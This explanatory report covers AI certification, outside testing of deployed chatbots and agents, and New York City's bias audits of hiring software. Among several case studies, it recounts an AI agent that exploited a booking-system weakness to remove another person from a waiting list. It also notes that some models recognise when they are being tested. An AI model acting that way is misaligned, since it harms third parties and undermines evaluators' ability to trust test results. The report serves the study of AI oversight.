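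KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to gain the certificate. Its platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers, unsafe content and "prompt injection", in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, reported being tested on thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. Both accounts come from companies publicizing their own certificates, and the number of tests means little without knowing how difficult they were and what the pass mark was.

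Frequent testing is probably the bigger advance. An agent can change whenever its deployer connects it to a new database or the supplier updates the underlying model, so test results from January may no longer apply in June. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. This keeps it current, but two companies certified a year apart may have met different requirements.

Scope matters here too. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, one platform that the firm built, and not every agent that its staff use.

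In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because an accountant can establish that a company restricts what its agent may do but may never try to break the restriction, while a tester can try to break it but learns little about whether staff will keep it in place later. A buyer would still need to check that the examination and the certification cover the same product over the same period.

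"Business risk" is also narrower than it may sound, since software that wrongly turns away a qualified applicant may cost its deployer nothing.

### A scheme for hospitals

A scheme for one sector can be more specific about how deployers should behave than a general standard, which has to suit every industry. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is for organisations that use AI in patient care, most of which buy it from someone else.

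It has seven elements. Hospitals should have a structure for governing AI, protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where relevant, and secure their data. They should monitor the quality of AI tools after installing them, assess risks and bias, and train their staff. They should also report AI safety incidents confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from them. Monitoring at each hospital is important because a tool that worked well on the vendor's data may do worse in a hospital with older patients or different equipment.

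The guidance is voluntary. When the two organisations issued it, they said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The Joint Commission accredits or certifies more than 22,000 healthcare organisations, so it could spread a certificate much faster than a start-up could. That number doesn't measure how many hospitals have adopted the AI guidance.

The Joint Commission's record with ordinary accreditation gives some idea of what to expect. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), by Miranda Lam and colleagues, used records of more than four million older patients to compare privately accredited hospitals, most of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with hospitals inspected by state agencies instead. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at the others, a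 difference that was not statistically significant. Readmissions for those conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4% against 23.2%, and surgical results were about the same. The study shows that private accreditation added little over state inspection, but it can't show whether inspection itself helps, because both groups were inspected in some way.

### Why bad websites bought privacy seals

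Nobody appears to have published a study of whether companies with AI certificates treat people better than companies without them. But the privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites from the late 1990s have a clear enough record to serve as a warning. Websites could display the seals to reassure visitors, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such private schemes as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

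*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held the seal with sites that did not, among about half a million of the most popular sites on the web. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of certified sites (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones.

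Sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms have more ways to fail such tests and may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman compared only these sites, the certified ones still did worse. A more serious objection to the measure is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict downloads or the number of emails. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, sent a test address 485 emails a week, which its privacy policy may well have allowed. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules.

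He explained the result by adverse selection, an idea economists first applied to used cars and insurance. It arises when one side of a deal knows something the other cannot see. A website's owner knows whether the site will send visitors a lot of spam, but visitors don't. The owner of an honest, reputable site gains little from a seal, while the owner of a dubious site gains a lot. A certifier that checks carefully will reject the dubious site, so its seal is evidence that a site is honest. But TRUSTe mostly relied on applicants' own accounts of their practices, which gave the owners of dubious sites the strongest reason to apply.

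Edelman put this as a simple condition from probability theory. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold the seal than untrustworthy ones. His figures show the reverse. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

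TRUSTe's seal survived, although a worthless seal should disappear once people stop believing in it. One explanation Edelman offers is that users learn slowly, so the early members' reputation keeps helping later ones. This fits TRUSTe's history. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, while 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. That count probably includes less popular sites missing from the main comparison, where the rate was 5.4%. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

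TRUSTe also decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 yearly checks of certified companies between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it rechecked every company each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

BBBOnLine, a rival scheme run by the Better Business Bureau, had better results. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau. Only three of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, or about 1%, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, and it had issued 631 certificates before it closed the privacy programme to new applicants. A certifier of AI companies could easily have to choose between strict checks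 and certifying many companies, because the checks that keep bad companies out also make a certificate slow and expensive to get.

### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 and ISO certificates involve much more checking than a TRUSTe seal did, at least when the auditors do their job. In 2026 a former client of Delve, an American start-up, alleged that some auditors had not done so. Delve sells software that helps companies gather evidence for SOC 2 and other audits, and investors had valued it at $300 million.

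According to *Delve*, the former client, writing anonymously as DeepDelver, published what were described as leaked reports and accused the company of hosting web pages that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also recounts accusations that evidence was fabricated and that audit firms approved reports without proper testing. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve's "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious certification businesses abroad, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

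Delve denies this. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on invented claims and screenshots taken out of context. The company also said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that the reports are similar because they use standard templates. Templates could explain some of the similarity, because auditors do reuse wording for common controls, but they would not explain identical test results at companies with different systems, if the leaked reports are genuine and contain such results.

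No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the claims against Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors. Those decisions show a loss of confidence in Delve, but they don't prove fraud.

The allegations are unproven, but they point to a practical problem for buyers. A customer of one of Delve's clients would have received a document with an auditor's name and a favourable opinion, but could hardly have told from it whether anyone had done the tests. Because buyers can't repeat the audit themselves, accreditation and inspection of auditors are meant to address this problem.

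### Certificates that came with better results

Studies of other certificates are more encouraging. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to manage its effects on the environment but sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American plants regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after they accounted for each plant's record and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification.

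A certificate for good management can come with better conduct, even if it sets no numerical limit. Responsible Care had produced no similar improvement in pollution before it introduced outside audits, which ISO 14001 had from the start. The audits may explain the difference, but the studies covered different companies and used different methods. Whichever certificates they held, the plants also had to answer to environmental regulators and report their emissions, while most companies that deploy AI report nothing comparable.

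Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), found that plants that applied ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than plants that held the same certificate but applied the standard poorly. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how thoroughly a company applies the standard.

Researchers have studied how information security certificates affect profits more than how they affect breaches, partly because companies hide breaches when they can. Carol Hsu, Tawei Wang and Ang Lu, in *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (2016), found no significant financial benefit from the main security-management certificate. Certified companies may still be more secure, since preventing an attack doesn't always show up in profits. There is even less evidence that SOC 2 reports reduce breaches.

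The most favourable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that requires specific technical protections. For example, a certified company has to install important security updates within 14 days, whereas a management-system standard would let it set its own deadline. An official evaluation in 2024 reported that organisations with the scheme's protections made 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful companies are more likely to sign up, so certification can't explain the whole difference. But security updates close holes that attackers use, so the protections probably account for some of it.

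## What testing a deployed system can and cannot show

A certificate for good management does not show how well a company's AI works, so someone also has to test the product. For most deployers, that product is an application built around another company's model. A retailer's chatbot, for example, combines a language model with the retailer's own instructions, its policy documents and filters that block unsuitable answers. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a company adds its own data and safeguards. The tester therefore has to examine the whole application.

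### Testing a refund chatbot

Suppose a retailer wants an outside tester to confirm that its customer-service chatbot does not invent refund terms. They first have to agree whether the refund policy must support everything the chatbot says or merely not contradict it. If the chatbot promises a £10 voucher with every refund and the policy never mentions vouchers, it fails the first test and passes the second. Standard measures of "faithfulness" may use either meaning, according to the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A tester whose measure checks only for contradictions could therefore pass a chatbot that invents terms.

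The next step is to choose measures. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, suggests splitting a long answer into separate claims and checking each one. In its example, a chatbot tells a customer that wireless headphones qualify for a refund, that the customer must return them within 14 days and pay the postage, and that the company will give a full refund within five to seven business days of receiving them. That makes five claims. The tester can then calculate two scores:

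precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expected answer

If the real deadline is ten days, four of the five claims are right and precision is 80%. If a full answer needed eight claims, completeness is 50%. But a customer who trusts the wrong deadline may lose the whole refund, so it would be better to fail any answer from this chatbot that gets a deadline or an amount wrong. The tester should also count refusals, because a chatbot that refuses every question makes no false claims.

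IMDA advises companies to set the pass mark before testing so that they can't move it after seeing the results, though it accepts later changes if properly justified. It gives no universal figure. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses and offers 1,600 prompts. A chatbot could give unsafe answers to 80 of those prompts and still reach 95%, although even one failure of the most serious kinds requires investigation. A retailer that sets its own pass mark has much the same freedom as under ISO/IEC 42001, so the mark belongs in the report next to the score.

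The tester then needs at least a way to send the chatbot questions automatically and a copy of the current refund policy. Most test cases should be ordinary questions, such as what happens if a customer has lost the receipt. Others should cover awkward cases, such as a sale item bought the day before the policy changed, or a customer who insists that a manager has already promised 90 days. Some need several turns, because a chatbot that refuses a request once may give in the fourth time. Someone who knows the policy well has to supply the right answers.

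A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so it's worth repeating at least some of the test cases. Judging the answers by hand is slow, so testers often use a second language model. IMDA cautions that these models can be inconsistent, can give longer answers higher marks and may have the same weaknesses as the system they are judging. People should therefore mark a sample themselves and check how often the model's marks match theirs.

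The final report should give the version of the chatbot, the test dates, the number and origin of the test cases, the pass mark, the failures and anything the tester could not see, rather than only stating that the chatbot passed.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the tester asks 300 independent questions and finds no invented terms. If the chatbot really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is

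(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

A chatbot that gives a bad answer in 1% of conversations has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 20, of getting through all 300 tests without one. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 bad answers in 100,000 conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

Dividing three by the number of tests run without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. An upper limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but a system that passes 50 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 6%.

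Even people who test AI for a living can miscalculate how many prompts they need. Both the Starter Kit and the foundation's pilot report say that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has only a 63% chance of seeing a single failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real conversations and that the judge catches every failure. If the tester made the 300 questions by rewording 30 originals ten times each, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, which would raise the upper limit to nearly 10%. If the judge misses half of all invented terms, the limit for 300 good questions doubles to 2%. Testers need to treat hostile questions separately, because they help measure how easily someone can break the chatbot, not how often an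 ordinary customer will get a wrong answer.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to try this kind of testing on real products. They paired 17 companies and public bodies that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Each product had to be live or in preparation for launch, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

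The systems included a hospital tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's email drafter and Changi Airport's visitor chatbot. Most were for staff, and only five served customers or citizens. In 12 cases, a person was involved before the output took effect. Relatively few systems were agents, so the pilot is a better guide to chatbots and summarising tools than to software that acts alone.

Testers focused most on inaccurate answers, then on breaches of rules specific to the system's use and on harmful or offensive content. Fewer tested for unfair bias. One of those few examined MIND Interview, a tool for screening job candidates, using impact ratios by sex and race, the measure used in New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software.

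Thirteen of the 17 had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data, which was the most common problem. Old records often needed new labels, and some systems were too new to have much past data. Five had problems with confidentiality, privacy or security, and another five with the technical connection to the product. Three found it hard to get the same result twice.

Some test results were hard to judge. The firm AIDX tested a Malaysian customer-service chatbot for content that might offend religious or racial sensitivities. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes a grey zone between acceptable and unacceptable answers, whose boundary depends on local culture and law. AIDX also lacked figures for comparable chatbots, which made it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded. A 4% success rate, for example, might be very good or very bad for that type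 of product.

Most firms ran small tests of a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Human reviewers and AI judges each evaluated 13 or 14 of the 17 systems (the report's text and table differ on which evaluated 14).

The organisers published a main report and a case study of each test, covering the risks, methods and lessons. They did not ask to see the test results, which were not made public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 17 systems did well, or whether any deployer fixed a fault because of the testing. Keeping the results private probably made it easier to recruit companies. The pilot shows that outside testing of working products is feasible and where difficulties arise, but not whether it affects conduct.

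IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each project lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an overview for participants, says the results are confidential to the deployer and the tester unless they agree otherwise. Regulators may observe unless a company objects.

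By May 2026 another 13 pairs had finished, bringing the total to 30 applications (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). The new group included an AI agent for hiring, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children, and a retailer's chatbot that may answer only from approved company information, much like the one in the refund example.

The programme has also led to attempts to develop common testing methods. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (Enterprise Singapore, 2026) calls it the first of its kind. In October the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).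 All five had been testers in the pilot. Each firm is accredited only for particular kinds of testing, so a retailer would need to check that its tester is accredited to test for invented answers.

### How much the tester can see

A tester who sees only the refund chatbot's outputs can establish that it gives wrong answers and estimate how often, but will find it much harder to establish why. Verify AI, a testing firm in the Singapore pilot, could see only the final answers of an insurer's road-safety chatbot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), the firm had difficulty finding the causes of invented answers because it couldn't see which documents the chatbot had retrieved.

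An application can also answer correctly by luck, as in IMDA's example of one that gives the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. The refund chatbot might repeat a common 14-day deadline that the model learned in training and that happens to match the retailer's. Its score would look perfect until the retailer changed its policy. A tester who can see the retrieved passages would notice the fault at once.

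At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm SoftServe used this deeper access to test the tool that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. SoftServe judged the final summary and also compared the facts the tool had extracted with a doctor's version. It then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. If the tool's recommendation was wrong, SoftServe could tell whether the tool had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

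How an AI agent reaches a result can matter more than the result. Chee recounts that an agent in Australia, while booking a gym class, used a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have passed the agent. IMDA's October 2026 guide to testing agents therefore covers the tools an agent uses, the information it opens and whether it stays within its permissions.

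*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it. This makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures and to uncover abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The paper also argues for what it calls outside-the-box access, to things such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which lets an auditor look for likely faults instead of guessing.

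Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises or through a secure connection, under legal duties of confidentiality. Most deployers can't give auditors a model's weights because they rent the model and don't have them. A retailer in this position can still provide its instructions to the model, its retrieval records and its complaints file, which are probably more useful than the weights for a question about refunds. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for outside audits of the largest AI developers also take access into account.

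Documents and staff can reveal problems that test prompts cannot. A tester might learn from them that customers have complained about a wrong deadline for months, or that anyone in the marketing department can change the chatbot's instructions. But, like a management certificate, they provide weaker evidence of how well the system performs.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed their assurance framework to combine both kinds of evidence. It has four parts. The first is a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use. The second is a set of interview questions for the people in each role, including users and people the system affects. The third is a "maturity matrix", a scoring guide that grades both the team's process and its results on four levels, from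 "lagging" to "industry-leading". The last is a report template. Its overall grades include one for inadequate access, so an assessor who was refused evidence can record that instead of guessing.

The researchers interviewed four employees in their trial on a private firm's document-tagging tool. The firm had built the tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The researchers interviewed seven people in the other trial, on a public agency's housing-allocation system that was still in testing. One staff member who would use the system had found no way to get solid information about its effects on people seeking housing.

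These findings are useful, and a test of outputs alone would have missed them, but the evidence is thin. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, so nobody could check whether the advice would have improved it. The researchers had also used interviews about that tool to design the maturity matrix, so the matrix could be expected to find the tool's problems when they applied it. In both cases, they collected no data on how well the system performed. They tested the half of the framework that deals with how people work much more thoroughly than the half that deals with results.

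The six outside experts gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation, without using it themselves. The researchers had found them through professional contacts and referrals, which is normal for a small profession but may favour people who already like the idea of assurance. Most thought the framework was sound and usable. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

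Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They want a longer study that randomly assigns some organisations to use the framework and measures whether their systems improve more than those of the other organisations. Nobody has done such a study. PwC, which sells AI testing, helped to fund the research, which is a reason to want an independent trial, although Kim and colleagues are open about the paper's limits.

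### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

Two audits of hiring software from about 2021 are too old to be evidence about the current products, but they are still good examples of how much depends on an audit's scope. HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments of job candidates, hired ORCAA, the auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The two companies agreed that the audit would cover one use of HireVue's products, its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA mainly asked interested groups what could go wrong.

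In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same announcement it said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that an auditor had cleared all of HireVue's products, or that the audit had covered facial analysis. That month Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised HireVue in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* for making the audit sound broader than it was.

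The audit of pymetrics went deeper into the software. The company had job applicants play simple computer games and compared their results with those of a customer's successful employees. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined the source code and data to see whether pymetrics carried out the fairness checks it described. They found that it did carry out the main one, which applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

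The academics who audited Pymetrics did not examine whether its games predict who will do a job well. A tool that picked applicants by lottery could also satisfy the four-fifths rule, so a rejected applicant might reasonably care more about whether the games predict performance. Pymetrics paid for the audit and agreed its scope with the academics, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The paper explains all this, which makes it much more useful than a press release, but a company that shortens the result to "independently audited" leaves these details out.

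### When results expire

A test result describes a system on the day of the test. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* tells buyers that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes. The refund chatbot could go wrong within a month, without any update to the model, if a manager told it to sound more generous or the retailer cut its refund period but left the old policy in the chatbot's files. Even if the system stays the same, its users can change. A chatbot that passed in English may do worse when the retailer opens in Malaysia and customers start mixing English with Malay.

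Even at the time of the test, the tested version may differ from the one in public use. Testers in at least two of the Singapore projects worked in a staging environment, a copy that companies use to try out software before release. Testing there protects real customers and their data. But the copy may have stricter filters or a newer policy document than the live system, and a company that wanted a flattering result could prepare a special version for the tester. To check for this, the tester can record the exact model, instructions and documents, compare them with the live system, and put some of the same questions to the public chatbot without warning.

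Some recent models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

The most obvious remedy is for the retailer to rerun its 300 questions whenever it alters the instructions, the documents or the model. This takes little work once the questions exist, but staff may gradually adjust the chatbot to those questions, so the tester should keep some questions from them and write new ones. The retailer also has to know when something has changed. A supplier may update a rented model without much notice, so a contract that requires notice would help.

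The other common proposal is to monitor the system in use. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists continuous monitoring and retesting as the last of four steps in IMDA's guide for agents. For the refund chatbot, this could mean checking a random sample of real conversations every week. If 3,000 conversations contained no invented terms, and reviewers reliably spotted such terms, the failure rate for that period would probably be below 0.1%. The sample would come from the version in use and from questions customers had asked. However, reviewers would need to protect customers' privacy, and monitoring finds a bad answer only after a customer has received it. An agent that can pay refunds by itself also needs limits on what it may do before someone checks.

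## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is online. Companies in Singapore's pilot could keep their test results private. New York's law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July, after two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. Because the summaries are public, researchers have been able to study this law more closely than most schemes for checking companies that use AI.

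### Who has to do what

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) places the duties on employers and employment agencies, although most employers rent their software from a vendor. Before using a covered tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion, the employer must obtain a "bias audit", a yearly calculation of how the tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. It must post a summary of the audit on the employment pages of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

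The auditor must not have helped build or run the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. Almost anyone else can do the audit. The city does not approve auditors, and the company that needs the audit normally chooses and pays the auditor.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though missing notices could add to that.

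An employer can comply with New York City's Local Law 144 whatever its audit finds. The law requires no specific action on the results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An employer whose software advances Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants still complies if it has the audit done, publishes the figures and gives the required notices. That employer may well be breaking discrimination law, but the department refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Illinois took a more direct approach and has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

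The law also covers a narrow range of software. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A retailer that uses résumé-scoring software and interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with work experience does not. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight the recruiters give the score in practice. Software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

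### How the audit measures bias

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through to an interview, the rates are 50% and 40%. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

The women's ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The auditor calculates ratios the same way for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex.

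For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants in the sample. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. But employers seldom draw the line at the median, so an accurate audit could miss a disparity in who advances. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

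People usually judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics used to check its games. Federal agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages one group. The women in the first example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a legal case.

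Small groups can produce alarming ratios by chance. Suppose a tool advanced half of all applicants by lottery, and each of the 14 combinations of sex and race had 30 applicants. The luckiest group would typically advance at about 65% and the unluckiest at about 35%, a ratio of just over 0.5 for a tool that cannot discriminate. The city's rules include an example of an imaginary "culture fit" tool with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, but the example has only 12 Asian women, and one more high score among them would raise the ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a ratio.

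Applicants who don't state their sex or race cause a bigger problem. Adding 40 applicants of unrecorded sex, four of whom advance, to the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women leaves the published ratio at 0.8, because the calculation excludes them. If all 40 were women, 44 of 140 women advanced, or 31%, and the ratio falls to about 0.63. If all 40 were men, the men's rate drops to 39%, slightly below the women's. The employer has to publish how many applicants fell into the unknown category but not how many of them advanced, so a reader of the summary could not do this calculation. The agency also forbids auditors to infer the missing details with software, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete.

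### The search for published audits

To learn what an ordinary job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs and may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

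Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Some employers had put the documents in website footers or among privacy policies and diversity statements. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The students found no report for about 95% of employers, and the public cannot tell whether these employers were complying with the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no report online might use no such software, or might use it in a way that the rules don't cover. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where the students did not find it, or be hiding a report it has. The researchers therefore don't know how many employers should have published one.

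Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed employers on the researchers' behalf to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But one employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The company may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

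A companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Lara Groves and colleagues, suggests that the published results may look good because companies withhold bad ones. The study draws on interviews with auditors, who said, as Wright and colleagues recount, that many if not most of the tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A company's lawyers might well advise against publishing, because a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant to sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines.

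These are auditors' recollections, and nobody can check them against the unpublished audits. The auditors' clients may not be typical, since a company that suspects a problem has more reason to call in an auditor. Still, the auditors had seen reports that researchers could not see, and they had little to gain from saying their clients ignored the law. If they are right, the nine low ratios out of 386 make hiring software look fairer than it is.

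### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of these audits for *Auditing the Audits*. Over 18 months they searched for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. A single report can cover several tools or jobs. They copied the figures into one dataset and checked each entry against the original. The work took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

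In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers calculated how much this could affect the results. In the example with 40 applicants of unrecorded sex, suppose a reader doesn't know how many of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40 of 140, if none advanced, to 80 of 140, if all did. Compared with the men's rate of 50%, that gives the women an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14.

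When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. That figure is deliberately pessimistic, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others. The true share could be lower than either figure. Still, a ratio of 0.85 is not reassuring when the sex or race of many applicants is unknown.

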